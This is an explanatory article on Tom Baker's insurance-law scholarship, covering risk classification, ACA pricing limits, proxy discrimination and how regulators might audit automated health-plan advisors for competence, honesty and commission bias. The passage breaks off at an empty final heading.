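# Tom Baker on insurance technology, big data and algorithmic pricing

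## Who is Tom Baker, and what has he written about technology in insurance?

Tom Baker is a scholar of insurance law at the University of Pennsylvania and a co-founder of Picwell, a company that built software for choosing health insurance. He has written about insurers since the 1990s. His work on insurance technology is more recent and deals mostly with automated services that help consumers decide which policy to buy. These services are part of Insurtech, a term for the use of new data and software to sell, price or underwrite insurance or settle claims, and also for the firms that do this.

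Baker clerked for a federal appeals judge, practiced at the law firm Covington & Burling and worked for the independent counsel in the Iran/Contra affair before he turned to teaching, according to *Tom Baker, JD*, a biography from Penn's Center for Health Incentives and Behavioral Economics (CHIBE). He directed the Insurance Law Center at the University of Connecticut for eleven years and moved to Penn in 2008. A biography from Penn LDI, the university's health economics institute, also titled *Tom Baker, JD*, lists him as Henry R. Silverman Professor of Law. Several other Penn biographies list him as holding the William Maul Measey chair, which he already held in 2014.

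Baker was also the Reporter, or principal drafter, of the *Restatement of the Law, Liability Insurance* (2019). The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, practicing lawyers and professors, publishes restatements, which set out the rules of a field of law and which American courts often rely on.

### One policy, from sale to claim

In *Regulating Robo Advice Across the Financial Services Industry* (2018), Baker and Benedict Dellaert, a professor of marketing at Erasmus University Rotterdam, define a robo advisor as an automated service that ranks financial products for consumers or matches consumers to them. A driver shopping for car insurance might use one directly, on a comparison site such as CoverHound, or through a human agent who reads its ranking off a screen.

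The next step is underwriting, in which the insurer decides whether to cover the applicant, on what terms and at what price. The insurer can draw on the application form, outside databases and, increasingly, telematics, the data that a car or phone transmits about how someone drives. The legal scholar Anya Prince, writing in UConn's insurance law journal (2026), describes car insurers feeding a growing number of such data points into AI systems to find correlations with driving risk. Prince sees real promise in this for road safety but warns that the same data can reveal a driver's health and protected traits.

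Insurers also use software when deciding what to pay after a crash. The law firm Alston & Bird, in *Insurance Insights* (2026), reports several lawsuits over claims-handling tools in property insurance. The plaintiffs allege that the tools rely on voices, names or credit scores that overlap with race, age or disability, so Black, elderly and disabled policyholders wait longer for their money. In health insurance, courts have let suits proceed that allege an insurer left decisions about medical necessity to an algorithm. Those rulings do not establish that the allegations are true.

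A simple example helps explain why insurers want so much data. Suppose 1,000 drivers buy the same cover. Nine hundred of them can each expect $400 of losses in a year, and the other hundred can each expect $1,400. Their claims will total about $500,000, so a premium of $500 each covers them, leaving aside the insurer's expenses and profit. These drivers form a risk pool, a group whose premiums together pay its members' claims.

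At $500, though, the low-risk drivers pay more than their expected losses. If half of them drop their cover, 550 drivers remain, with expected losses of $320,000, and the premium has to rise to about $582. That gives the remaining low-risk drivers a stronger reason to leave. This problem is called adverse selection, the tendency of people with higher expected losses to buy more insurance when the price does not reflect their risk.

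Insurers usually respond with risk classification, sorting applicants into groups by expected loss so that they can charge or treat each group differently. In the example, the insurer would charge low-risk drivers $400 and high-risk drivers $1,400. The low-risk drivers would then have no reason to leave, but the high-risk drivers would pay almost three times what they paid in the shared pool, and some might go without insurance. Better data lets insurers divide applicants into smaller groups. The extreme case is personalized pricing, where the insurer uses detailed data to set a premium for each person.

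Baker has also worked on an alternative to classification. His Wharton profile, *Tom Baker*, includes the abstract of a paper in which he and Peter Siegelman propose a health insurance policy for young adults who believe they will not fall ill. The policy would pay a cash bonus to those who stay healthy. The bonus would attract low-cost people to the pool without sorting anyone by health.

### Who regulates American insurers

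In the United States, this job belongs mainly to the states, an arrangement Congress confirmed in the McCarran–Ferguson Act of 1945. Each state has an insurance department that licenses companies and agents and checks that insurers can pay their claims. For many kinds of policy, it also reviews prices and wording. The departments coordinate through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which drafts model rules. A model rule has no legal force until a state adopts it, so the law on the same pricing software can differ from state to state. Texas, for instance, concentrates on preventing intentional discrimination, as Alston & Bird note, while other states go further.

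Federal law matters most in health insurance. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 limits how much health insurers can vary prices by risk, and Medicare, the federal program for older and disabled people, has its own rules for its private plans. Banks and securities firms, by contrast, answer to powerful federal agencies.

Noah (2026), in *The Enshittification of Private Insurance*, calls regulating insurers at the state level "a really bad idea." Baker and Dellaert don't discuss whether states should regulate insurers. They ask regulators in all three sectors, at any level of government, to share what they learn about automated advice.

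### The relevant writings

Penn Carey Law's *Complete Works of Tom Baker* runs to five books and 46 articles. Most concern liability insurance, malpractice and litigation. A handful bear on data and algorithms:

- In *Containing the Promise of Insurance* (2003), Baker takes up risk classification and questions how far the threat of adverse selection justifies it.
- In a 2011 essay on the Affordable Care Act, he describes the law as a new social contract, which pursues solidarity in health care through private insurance, markets and individual choice.
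- Between 2013 and 2019 he worked with Eric Johnson, Dellaert and others on experiments that tested how people choose among health plans and whether a different layout of the options helps them.
- In the 2018 essay on robo advice, he and Dellaert set out what regulators need to understand about automated advisors and in what order they should act.
- In *Uncertainty > Risk* (2021), he uses the runoff market, where companies manage old policies that an insurer no longer sells, to argue that insurance is chiefly a business of managing uncertainty, with predictable risk playing a smaller part than lawyers suppose.

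Baker writes at length about advice and sales. He addresses pricing only indirectly, in the 2003 article, the 2011 essay and the 2021 article, and says hardly anything about automated claims handling. As far as Penn's lists and the recent law reviews show, he has published no article devoted to machine-learned pricing, so readers have to infer his position on it from what he wrote about classification and uncertainty.

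His work since 2022 does little to fill the gap. The closest is a 2024 article in the *Journal of Marketing*, the published version of the 2019 experiments on how to present health plans to buyers. He has also written with Anja Shortland on ransomware insurance and with Kenneth Abraham on the history of insurance. In *Where's the Insurance in Mass Tort Litigation?* he studies how companies that face thousands of injury suits use their liability policies.

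His newest article, *What is Insurance for Tort Law?* (2026), is about the place of liability insurance in accident law, but one of its arguments is also relevant to prediction in insurance. Baker argues that courts should not shape liability rules around forecasts of what insurers will be able to cover, because insurers themselves cannot reliably make such forecasts, and he cites *Uncertainty > Risk* in support. His argument concerns new kinds of liability, so we can't infer from it what he thinks of a model that predicts next year's car accidents from millions of past ones, a task for which insurers have far better data.

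The program of a May 2025 conference, UConn Law's *AI, Insurance Law, and Regulation* (2025), lists Baker on a panel about how insurance might influence AI and the law that governs it. Prince and the algorithm auditor Cathy O'Neil were among the speakers on a separate panel about discrimination by insurers' own AI. Afterwards UConn Law (2025) quoted Baker as pleased to hear how "insurance entrepreneurs are tooling up" for AI, which is too general to count as a view on underwriting or pricing. His other current projects are less related to insurance technology: long-term care insurance, and a 2025–2026 fellowship for research on intermarriage and conversion among American Jews, which Katz Center's *Tom Baker* describes.

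Other scholars have written about questions Baker leaves open. Daniel Schwarcz of the University of Minnesota, who moderated the discrimination panel, has written an article on AI in claims handling. According to Property Insurance Coverage Law, a blog for policyholders, the article's question is whether an insurer may use AI to deny, delay or reduce a claim while pretending that a person made the decision. Nothing in Baker's published work commits him to Schwarcz's arguments.

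### Picwell and the authors' interests

Baker has direct experience with automated advice through Picwell, a company whose software recommended health plans. The launch announcement, InsuranceNewsNet's *Picwell Launches First Predictive Recommendation Engine For Health Plan Selection* (2014), lists him on the executive team with two health economists, Jonathan Kolstad and Robert Town. Picwell started in Philadelphia in 2012, according to its investor MassMutual Ventures. An early client was Aon Hewitt, whose health insurance exchange served more than 300,000 retirees and their families. Jellyvision acquired Picwell in 2022.

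The product combined machine learning with records of other people's medical care. Picwell explained it to employees in *Employee Benefits Decision Support* (2019). The user enters each household member's age and gender, along with the household's income, medical visits over the past twelve months and regular prescriptions. The software finds similar people in a database of millions and uses their records to predict what the household would spend under each available plan. The user also answers questions about how much risk they are willing to bear and whether the household could pay a large unexpected bill. The software adjusts its predictions for those answers, compares the result with each plan's premium, and gives each plan a single score.

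Users also see an estimated total cost for each plan, which is the premium plus the average out-of-pocket spending of similar people, minus any employer contribution. The average can look high. In Picwell's own illustration, two people out of ten spend $500 on care in a year, six spend $1,000, one spends $3,000 and one spends $8,000. Most spend $1,000, but the average is $1,800. The tool shows the average because the user might be the one with the $8,000 bill.

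The score depends on some judgments that a user would not notice. It ignores which doctors and hospitals a plan includes, and Picwell told users to check that themselves. It also assumes that anyone in an eligible plan will use a health savings account, a tax-free account for medical bills, and it counts the tax saved in the plan's favor. Someone who pays tax at 22 percent would save $220 on a $1,000 contribution. A household with no money to put into such an account could therefore see a score that is too high for that plan.

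Picwell predicted what a person would cost on behalf of the buyer and set no prices, whereas an underwriter uses the same kind of prediction to set a premium or refuse cover. This is one reason Baker's experience at Picwell applies only partly to the debate about pricing.

*Managing Intelligence* (Gruber, Handel and colleagues, 2020) provides field evidence that the tool worked. It covers about 800 agents at a large private exchange for Medicare plans, which assigned customers to agents at random. In 2015, before the exchange built Picwell's scores into the agents' software, the average customer was in a plan that cost $1,260 more than the best one available, or 30 percent of total costs. The agents had given premiums six to seven times as much weight as expected out-of-pocket spending, although a dollar of either costs the customer the same. By 2017, with the scores on screen, the two weights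 were almost equal. Gruber and colleagues estimate that the change in how agents chose plans saved customers $278 on average, and calls became about a fifth shorter. Agents gave doctor networks as much weight as before, so the software does not seem to have crowded out knowledge that they had and it lacked.

Every agent got the tool, so the study had no untreated group in 2017. The $278 is therefore an estimate from a model that applies the 2015 decision habits to the 2017 plans. The study also found that when people choose better for themselves, sicker people sort more sharply into generous plans and healthier people into less generous ones. This adverse selection could raise the price of generous cover if everyone used such a tool.

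That study's four authors all own stakes in Picwell. Samuel Kina worked there when the study came out, and Kolstad was on the executive team at the 2014 launch. Baker did not co-write the study, but the 2018 essay warrants similar caution because he and Dellaert both had ties to firms that stood to gain or lose from the rules they were discussing. According to its opening note, Baker co-founded Picwell, and Dellaert sits on the supervisory board of Independer.nl, the largest online insurance broker in the Netherlands.

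Some of their advice suits such firms. Baker and Dellaert warn regulators against holding automated advisors to a higher standard than human ones, at least while the market is small. They also argue that a well-designed robo advisor will be more competent than most human advisors, though they concede that the words "well designed" amount to "stacking the deck." But they also want regulators to acquire the expertise to inspect algorithms and data. Inspection costs a vendor money, though an established company might bear the cost more easily than a new rival.

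The connection is most useful where the essay describes how such a tool works and where a designer could bias it, because few law professors have helped build one. It is much less useful on how automated advisors compare with human ones, a question better answered with evidence from people who have no stake in the answer.

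## What does Baker's work imply about personalized pricing and fairness?

Baker's writing on premiums concerns older methods of sorting people by risk, so applying it to machine learning takes some inference. He mainly argues that sorting can break up the pools it is meant to protect, and that charging by risk is a moral decision.

### How sorting breaks up a pool

In *Containing the Promise of Insurance*, Baker calls adverse selection a "dual" problem because the steps insurers take against it, including risk classification, can themselves drive people out of the shared pool.

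In a hypothetical example, an insurer covers 100 people. Eighty have expected losses of $500 a year each and twenty have expected losses of $2,000 each, so the total is $80,000 and the break-even premium, ignoring expenses, is $800. A rival buys better data, identifies forty of the low-risk people and offers them cover for $600. The first insurer now has sixty members with total expected losses of $60,000 and has to charge $1,000 each to break even. If the rival finds all eighty low-risk people, the premium for the remaining twenty rises to $2,000.

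Nobody in this example became healthier or more careful, so expected losses are still $80,000, and the rival has also paid for data. The low-risk members left because a competitor could identify them, not because they thought insurance was a bad deal. The first insurer's obvious response is to buy the same data, and the 2003 essay calls the result a classification "arms race." An insurer that falls behind loses its low-risk customers and takes on the high-risk ones that others turn away.

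Machine learning seems to fit this account well, though that is an inference. An insurer has a reason to adopt any cheaper way to find low-risk customers, and its rivals then have a reason to follow. But the example leaves out one possible benefit. If a driver brakes more gently because an app is recording the car, total losses fall and there is less to pay overall.

Insurers may need to do less sorting to survive than fears of adverse selection suggest. Siegelman, Baker's co-author on the cash-bonus proposal, called adverse selection "an exaggerated threat" in a 2004 article. Thomas, in *Some Novel Perspectives on Risk Classification* (2007), goes further and argues that some adverse selection may be good for the public. He would judge a market by its "loss coverage," the share of the population's expected losses that insurance pays for.

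Suppose forty low-risk people in the invented pool refuse to pay the pooled price and go uninsured. The sixty who stay account for $60,000 of expected losses, or 75 percent of the total. Now suppose the insurer charges by risk, all the low-risk people buy, and twelve of the twenty high-risk people can't afford $2,000. Eighty-eight people are insured, but they account for only $56,000, or 70 percent. Other numbers could reverse this result, so the case for sorting depends on how many people drop out at each price.

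### Accurate prices that people rejected

The 2003 essay also looks at three disputes over who should pay more or be excluded. In the nineteenth century, fraternal societies, which insured their own members, argued about whether to charge by age. In the mid-twentieth century, the dispute was over whether employers whose workers claimed more unemployment benefits should pay more for unemployment insurance. In the late twentieth century, insurers tried to exclude battered women from life, health and disability cover. Baker concludes that risk classification "reflects moral commitments" and is not a neutral, technical solution.

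The last dispute is the clearest example. A woman whose partner beats her may well have higher expected medical costs, so an insurer that refused to cover her could have estimated those costs correctly. The practice still caused an outcry, and the Affordable Care Act now forbids group and individual health plans from basing eligibility on conditions that result from domestic violence.

This suggests that a machine-learning model could bring the same practice back without anyone at the insurer choosing it. It might charge a battered woman more because she had moved often or visited emergency rooms.

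### The Affordable Care Act's answer

Baker (2011), in *Health Insurance, Risk, and Responsibility after the Patient Protection and Affordable Care Act*, describes how Congress limited personalized pricing for people who buy their own health insurance and for small employers. Insurers in those markets may not price by health status. They may vary the price of a plan only by whether it covers an individual or a family, where the buyer lives, age, and tobacco use. They may charge the oldest adults at most three times what they charge the youngest, and tobacco users at most one and a half times what they charge comparable non-users.

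Baker reads these limits as a partial rejection of actuarial fairness, the principle that each person's premium should match that person's expected losses. Under that principle, an insurer discriminates unfairly when it charges two people with the same risk different prices, but not when it charges a sick person more than a healthy one. The Act also uses the word "discrimination" for charging the sick person more. Age and tobacco use still affect the price, however, and in his reading the Act requires regulators to "contain and limit" actuarial fairness without getting rid of it.

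Limits on price don't stop insurers from sorting people through the design of the product. For example, a plan with a narrow choice of doctors and a free gym membership may attract healthy people and put off sick ones. Baker calls this "risk classification by design." He expected the Act, partly through two financial rules, to reduce this practice but not end it.

One rule makes it much less profitable for insurers to attract only low-cost customers. In the individual market, insurers must spend at least 80 percent of premiums on medical care and improving its quality, or refund the difference, so they can keep at most 25 cents for each dollar of such spending. (Baker's own calculation uses the 85 percent minimum for large groups, which gives 17.6 cents.) In the invented pool, an insurer that attracted only the 80 low-risk people could keep up to $10,000, while one that covered all 100 people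 could keep up to $20,000.

The other rule moves money between plans. Suppose one plan has the eighty low-risk people, another has the twenty high-risk people, and both charge $800. The first collects $64,000 and expects to pay out $40,000. The second collects $16,000 and also expects to pay out $40,000. Transferring $24,000 from the first plan to the second lets both break even at $800.

Calculating such transfers still requires predicting what each person will cost. Baker points out that the Act therefore won't end demand for technology that assesses individual risk, but will shift its use from pricing to these transfers. He wrote this before insurers had today's models, but it implies that a very accurate model could help hold a pool together if regulators used it to compensate insurers that cover expensive people.

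The essay also allows for rewarding people for what they do. Employers may offer rebates of up to 30 percent of the premium through wellness programs. Baker thinks the rules favor rewards for effort over rewards for already being healthy, since everyone can try to be healthy even if not everyone can succeed. He doesn't apply this reasoning to telematics, but it would seem to allow a discount for gentle braking and rule out a surcharge based on signs in the same data that the driver was ill.

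The 2011 essay is about health care, which Congress decided to treat partly as a shared responsibility. Congress backed the price limits with subsidies and a legal duty to buy insurance, so that low-risk people would have reasons to stay insured. Nearly every state makes drivers buy car insurance, but without comparable subsidies. The essay does not say that car or home insurers should follow the health rules.

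### Can an insurer know what a person's risk is?

Under economists' strict definition of actuarial fairness, the premium has to reflect all the available information, including what only the buyer knows. An insurer with complete information could charge each member of the invented pool $500 or $2,000 regardless of the other members' risks. The members would then share only the luck of who has an accident in a given year.

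Real insurers don't have that information. Baker noted in 2011 that people know things about themselves that insurers don't, and that insurers stop investigating when it costs more than it earns. Cheaper data and better models presumably lead insurers to investigate further, which would move prices closer to the theoretical extreme.

In *Uncertainty > Risk*, Baker (2021) argues that insurers manage so much uncertainty that legal scholars' picture of insurance is a "caricature." Those scholars, among whom he counts himself for a 2011 article, imagined that insurers sell protection against losses whose total cost they can accurately predict. If that were true, prices based on risk would be efficient and, in most circumstances, fair.

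The argument relies on a distinction that the economist Frank Knight drew in 1921 between risk, where an insurer can predict total losses but not which customers will have them, and uncertainty, where it can't predict even the total. Asbestos is one of Baker's main examples. Insurers sold liability policies to asbestos companies from the 1940s onward, and in the 1960s and 1970s courts expanded those companies' liability in ways that no one had priced in. Baker also cites the sociologists Richard Ericson and Aaron Doyle, who found a great deal of uncertainty even in life insurance, where insurers have centuries of data on deaths. In an earlier article, *The shifting terrain of risk and uncertainty on the liability insurance field* (2013), Baker argued that insurers often can't calculate risks reliably "except in hindsight," and that competition for premiums pushes them to insure losses they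 can't predict.

More data probably does weaken this argument for ordinary consumer insurance, because insurers can be wrong about total losses and still right about who is riskier. Suppose repair costs rise unexpectedly and add 25 percent to everyone's losses in the invented pool. Expected losses become $625 and $2,500. The insurer has charged everybody too little, but the high-risk members still cost four times as much as the others. *Uncertainty > Risk* therefore gives little reason to doubt that a model trained on millions of accidents can rank drivers. It gives more reason to doubt an insurer who presents a premium as the true price of one person's risk, since no amount of past data can reveal how the law or people's behavior will change.

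Cyber insurance is a useful test because insurers there have plenty of data and the hazard keeps changing. In a 2019 article, Baker asked how insurers had managed for over twenty years to cover cyber risks that their underwriters "don't (and can't) fully understand." For *The Technologization of Insurance* (2021), Shauhin Talesh and Bryan Cunningham studied what new technology had done for these insurers. They interviewed sixty people in the field, attended industry conferences and analyzed a large dataset from a company that supplies data to insurers. They found that big data and AI had changed how insurers underwrote, priced and offered security advice, but judged the effects largely symbolic. The tools did little to improve customers' security or help insurers manage uncertainty.

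That supports Baker, within limits. Hackers change their methods in response to defenses, and one software flaw can hit thousands of policyholders at once, whereas car accidents are more numerous and more independent of each other. The study is also five years old, and AI tools have improved a great deal since then. The study shows that insurers can adopt data-heavy methods without gaining much predictive power, but not that this happens in car or home insurance.

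### What counts as a fair price

Kenneth Abraham set out the basic conflict in *Efficiency and Fairness in Insurance Risk Classification* (1985). If two people have different expected losses, it seems natural for them to pay different premiums. But insurance also lets a group share losses, and the more closely each premium matches the individual's expected losses, the less the group shares.

The industry takes the first view. State laws commonly require that rates be "adequate, not excessive, and not unfairly discriminatory," and insurers argue that a price difference is fair if differences in expected cost justify it. On this view, when someone pays less than their expected cost, other people have to pay the difference. But the law sometimes rejects accurate prices. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled that an employer could not use gender-based pricing for its workers' pensions, even though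 women on average live longer and so collect more payments.

Another egalitarian case for charging by risk considers what people gain from insurance instead of what they pay. At the pooled price of $800, a high-risk member of the invented pool gets cover with an expected value of $2,000, while a low-risk member gets cover worth $500. If each pays their own expected cost, both gain the same kind of benefit, protection from bad luck during the year. This argument is stronger than the usual warning about adverse selection because it would apply even if no one could leave the pool. But it takes people's existing risks as given. Someone born with a serious illness has already had bad luck, and Baker thinks the Affordable Care Act reflects a belief that such luck should not decide who pays for health care.

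Helveston (2016), in *Consumer Protection in the Age of Big Data*, applies a similar objection directly to insurers' use of data. He accepts that better data can make prices more accurate and help prevent losses, but argues that it could lead insurance to worsen the effects of luck instead of softening them. People might also have to change how they live, or give up rights, to get affordable cover. Helveston would leave commercial insurance largely alone, but he favors more intervention in policies sold to individuals, including community rating, which means charging everyone in a community the same price.

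Rick Swedloff is more divided in *Risk Classification's Big Data (R)evolution* (2014). He expects algorithms to help insurers predict losses and combat adverse selection, but warns that they may reduce risk spreading, invade privacy and find unexpected correlations that raise prices for vulnerable groups.

Existing law gives those groups uneven protection. For *Understanding Insurance Antidiscrimination Laws* (2014), Ronen Avraham, Kyle Logue and Daniel Schwarcz collected the rules of all fifty states and the District of Columbia. The rules varied widely by state, type of insurance and trait. A surprising number of jurisdictions had no insurance law restricting the use of race, religion or national origin.

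### Proxy discrimination and price optimization

Proxy discrimination means treating people differently through a neutral-looking variable that stands in for a protected trait. Suppose an insurer charges more to people who shop at certain stores, and shopping there predicts claims only because it reveals the shoppers' race. The insurer is then using race, even though it has never recorded it. Disparate impact is broader and covers any rule that leaves a protected group worse off, whether or not the rule relies on a proxy for the trait.

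Price optimization adjusts premiums to what each customer is likely to tolerate, not to expected losses. If two drivers each have expected losses of $500, the insurer may charge $650 to the one who never compares prices and $550 to the other.

The difference matters because the industry's own standard, actuarial fairness, forbids price optimization but can permit proxy discrimination. Price optimization charges people with the same risk different prices, while proxy discrimination relies on a variable that does predict losses. An insurer could therefore show that all its prices follow expected cost and still be charging people by race.

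Schwarcz argues in *Towards a Civil Rights Approach to Insurance Anti-Discrimination Law* (2020) that insurance law should borrow the idea of disparate impact from civil rights law. An insurer whose practices harmed a protected group would then have to justify them with more than a correlation with losses. Insurers object that this would force them to depart from risk-based pricing.

Baker has not taken a side on whether personalized pricing is fair. Baker and Dellaert mention concerns that automation may "entrench historical unfairness," but they are writing about advice rather than pricing. In 2011 Baker borrowed the term "disparate impact" to argue that regulators should tolerate some health plans that happen to attract healthier people, such as cheap plans with a tightly controlled network of doctors. He was writing about health status and plans that might lower costs for everyone, so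 the remark has little bearing on race or car insurance.

One apparently simple remedy is to keep race, and anything closely related to it, out of the model. Talia Gillis and Jann Spiess tested this for loans in *Big Data and Discrimination* (2019). They took real records of mortgage applications in Boston, simulated which borrowers would default, and trained a machine-learning model to predict those defaults, as a lender might do to set interest rates. They then compared the predictions for white and minority borrowers with race included, with race excluded, and with the variables most correlated with race excluded as well.

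The gap between the groups barely changed, because the remaining variables together carried much of the information that Gillis and Spiess had removed. They also note that removing inputs can widen a gap. The defaults in the exercise were simulated, so it doesn't measure discrimination by any actual lender. The exercise concerned credit rather than insurance, but the mechanism doesn't depend on the product. An insurer with hundreds of data points about each driver could delete race, postcode and credit score and still charge much the same prices. To check for this, someone would have to compare the premiums that different groups pay, which requires information about race that many insurers don't collect.

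## How would Baker have regulators examine an automated insurance advisor?

Baker and Dellaert start from the rules for human intermediaries, such as insurance agents and mortgage brokers, which are meant to ensure that intermediaries are competent and honest and recommend suitable products. They apply the same three tests to robo advisors, then set out which parts of the software a regulator would have to inspect to tell whether it passes.

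### Competence, honesty and suitability

Their main example is a health insurance advisor of the kind Baker's company Picwell built. It is competent if it can help people choose a plan with appropriate cover at a reasonable cost. The right plan for someone depends on the premium, but also on how much they fear a large bill, which doctors they want to see and how closely they will let an insurer manage their care.

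An honest advisor must make true statements about the plans, the purchase and its own pay. It must also describe the basis of its recommendations accurately, tell people if it has left some plans out, and disclose any payment that could bias it. The advice itself must be free of that bias, so an advisor that disclosed its commissions but still favored the plans that paid the most would not qualify as honest.

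A suitable plan is one that fits the particular buyer. Regulators have to check the suitability of human agents' advice separately, by reviewing individual sales, because a competent agent can still make mistakes or give in to a conflict of interest. Baker and Dellaert think that suitability and competence go together in software, since a competent robo advisor will by definition recommend only suitable products. Regulators still have to find out whether a particular robo advisor is competent, so Baker and Dellaert suggest trying it on difficult test cases.

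### The comparison with human advisors

They argue that even an unbiased human agent mostly offers rules of thumb. In their example, a large American university has four health plans. An experienced broker might say that professors and hospital doctors prefer the expensive plan with a low deductible (the amount a patient pays before the insurance starts to contribute), while staff and healthy young faculty prefer the cheaper plan with a limited network of doctors. That may be right on average but wrong for a senior professor who would rather have a few thousand dollars more to spend each year. Software like Picwell's can predict each person's costs under fifty plans as easily as under four.

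*Regulating Robo Advisors Across the Financial Services Industry*, an earlier slide presentation by Baker and Dellaert (2016), listed such advantages under the heading "in theory," including being unbiased, transparent and fully competent at the math. Baker and Dellaert concede that assuming a "well designed" advisor favors the robo advisor from the start, and they do not expect every robo advisor to be well designed. Many of the firms that build or buy this software earn commissions, and it would be naive to assume that they will always choose the design best for the customer.

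They warn against holding software to a higher standard than people, but only for now. Research in several fields has found that even simple algorithms regularly outperform people at this kind of task, so a "super-human standard" may become appropriate once robo advisors have more of the market and regulators have learned more about them.

Comparing software with fallible humans is a reasonable test of competence, because banning a tool that beats the available alternative would leave buyers worse off. The comparison works less well as a test of honesty, because software could save the average customer money compared with a human agent and still push some customers toward plans that pay a high commission. Baker and Dellaert say that a ranking algorithm should not take commissions into account at all. This is more than they expect of human agents, since they doubt that people paid by commission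 could always meet that standard.

### What a regulator should inspect

Baker and Benedict Dellaert divide a robo advisor into four components: the algorithm, the data about customers and products, the choice architecture and the computer infrastructure. Choice architecture is how options are presented, including their order, number, grouping and defaults.

The algorithm ranks the products or matches a customer to one. To judge whether it is competent, a regulator could ask the firm for:

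- an explanation of the model and of the data behind it
- evidence that those data were appropriate for the purpose
- an explanation of the outcomes the algorithm is meant to achieve
- evidence that it performs as designed
- the firm's own measures of success, and what it does in response to them
- the alternatives that the designers considered and rejected
- anything else that specialists in the product think relevant

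The regulator would judge honesty by comparing what the firm tells customers about the algorithm with what it tells the regulator. The firm would also have to show that neither commission size nor a proxy for it affects the ranking. A proxy might be a bonus for "preferred partners" if those are the insurers that pay the most. These requests depend on a person being able to follow the algorithm's logic, which Baker and Dellaert believed was possible for most robo advisors in 2018.

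A good algorithm still gives bad advice if it lacks the right data. Public sources cover traded securities and some health insurance, but for most other products the firm must get details from the companies that sell them. An insurer may refuse because it regards its prices as confidential or expects its product to compare badly. Customers may not know how often they saw a doctor last year, and whoever holds the records may be unable or unwilling to share them.

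The regulator should ask whether the firm has drawn its data from reasonable sources, whether any gaps bias the ranking against the customer, and how the firm handled those gaps and why. It should also consider whether it has the power to make more data available. It should then check whether the data are accurate and complete. In the authors' experience, people who work with data always expect to find errors, but others are too trusting, so an inexperienced regulator might accept a firm's assurances without asking how it tests its data or handles missing entries.

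Regulators need to inspect the choice architecture separately because the way a firm displays results can undo a fair ranking. A confusing layout might lead customers away from the best product or put them off buying altogether, and a dishonest firm might use layout to promote whatever pays it most. Regulators could ask to see the firm's experiments with different layouts and check that it adopted the one that worked best for customers. In 2016 the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American securities brokers, published a report on good practice in digital investment advice. Baker and Dellaert praise it as forward-thinking but criticize it for omitting choice architecture.

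They say least about computer infrastructure (the security and stability of the systems) because it is outside their expertise and regulators were already working on it. They worry mainly that very demanding requirements could keep new firms out, and they would exempt small newcomers that sell only to businesses with good reason to check the systems themselves.

Many services also pass the customer to a person, who answers questions and closes the sale. Baker and Dellaert say this makes "bait and switch" possible, in which the software recommends one plan and the salesperson then brings up another or stresses a feature that the software did not. They propose that firms record both the recommendation and the purchase. If customers who talk to a salesperson keep ending up in plans that pay higher commissions, the firm would have to explain why that is good for those customers. They argue that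 keeping these records would cost little, because a well-run firm should collect the information anyway.

### An invented audit

The essay does not include a worked example of an audit, but an invented case shows how test customers could reveal a hidden commission. Suppose an advisor offers two health plans. Plan A costs $6,000 a year in premiums and Plan B costs $3,600. A light user expects to pay $300 out of pocket under A or $900 under B. A heavy user expects to pay $1,000 under A or $5,000 under B. In total, B is cheaper for the light user and A for the heavy user.

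The advisor earns $500 for selling plan A and $100 for selling plan B. It tells customers that it ranks plans by total cost, but the software subtracts five times the commission from each plan's cost and lists the plan with the lowest result first.

| Test customer | Plan | Expected total cost | Commission | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light user | A | $6,300 | $500 | $3,800 |
| Light user | B | $4,500 | $100 | $4,000 |
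| Heavy user | A | $7,000 | $500 | $4,500 |
| Heavy user | B | $8,600 | $100 | $8,100 |

The heavy user gets the right answer, so an auditor who tested only that customer would find nothing wrong. The light user sees A first and would pay $1,800 too much by choosing it. To find out why, the auditor can rerun the light user's case with both commissions set to $100. A now scores $5,800 and B scores $4,000, so B moves to the top. Nothing that matters to the customer has changed, so the commission must be affecting the ranking.

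A smaller bias would be harder to detect. If the software subtracted only the commission from each plan's total, both of these customers would get the right answer. A third customer, who expects to pay $700 out of pocket under A and $2,900 under B, would not. The true totals are $6,700 for A and $6,500 for B, but the software would score them at $6,200 and $6,400 and rank A first. An auditor therefore needs many test customers, especially ones for whom the plans are almost equally good.

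Changing the commissions would not reveal a proxy for them. Suppose the firm deletes the commission from its formula and gives A a "partner bonus" of $2,500 and B one of $500. The formula would then produce the original scores whatever commissions the auditor entered. But the light user's result would still look wrong when compared with the true costs, and the auditor could ask the firm to justify the bonus. There might be an innocent reason for ranking A first, such as a wider choice of doctors, so the auditor has to specify what each test customer wants as well as what care they need.

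The auditor also needs independent figures for those costs. If the firm's data wrongly put the light user's out-of-pocket spending under B at $3,000, the formula would rank A first even if it included no bonus or commission. An auditor who relied on the firm's data would wrongly conclude that the ranking was correct.

### Experiments on helping buyers

*Can Consumers Make Affordable Care Affordable?* (Johnson, Hassin and colleagues, 2013), the earliest of Baker's experiments on choosing health plans, tested whether people could find the cheapest plan for a family of three when they knew how much care the family would need. Most participants resembled the people expected to use the Affordable Care Act's new insurance marketplaces, and the analysis included only participants who passed a test on basic insurance terms.

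The task was mostly arithmetic. For each plan, participants had to add twelve monthly premiums, the fees for the expected doctor visits, and the smaller of their other medical costs and the deductible. With nine visits and $900 of other costs, a plan with a $400 premium, a $20 fee per visit and a $1,000 deductible would cost $5,880.

In the first of six experiments, 42 percent chose the cheapest of four plans and 21 percent chose the cheapest of eight, the latter statistically no better than guessing. Paying people for correct answers did not help. In a later experiment, a calculator that showed each plan's annual cost raised the success rate by about ten points, but only to 47 percent. Columbia MBA students given the same task were right 73 percent of the time.

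In the sixth experiment, everyone got a short lesson on calculating annual cost. People given no further help chose plans that cost an average of $533 more than the cheapest. For those who also had a calculator and a default, meaning the site had already selected the cheapest plan, the average difference fell to $77. Of the people given a default, 21 percent switched to another plan, so people did not simply accept whatever the site had selected.

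Participants' confidence also had almost no relation to whether they were right. It averaged between 6.6 and 7.6 on a nine-point scale. This supports Baker and Dellaert's argument that regulators can't rely on customers to detect bad advice.

Researchers outside Baker's group have also found that recommendations help. In the experiment in *Can Plan Recommendations Improve the Coverage Decisions of Vulnerable Populations*, fewer than half of the participants chose the best plan without help. A recommendation raised the chance of choosing the plan with the lowest expected spending by 21 percentage points, although of the three kinds tested, only those from physicians and the government made a significant difference.

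### Experiments on steering them

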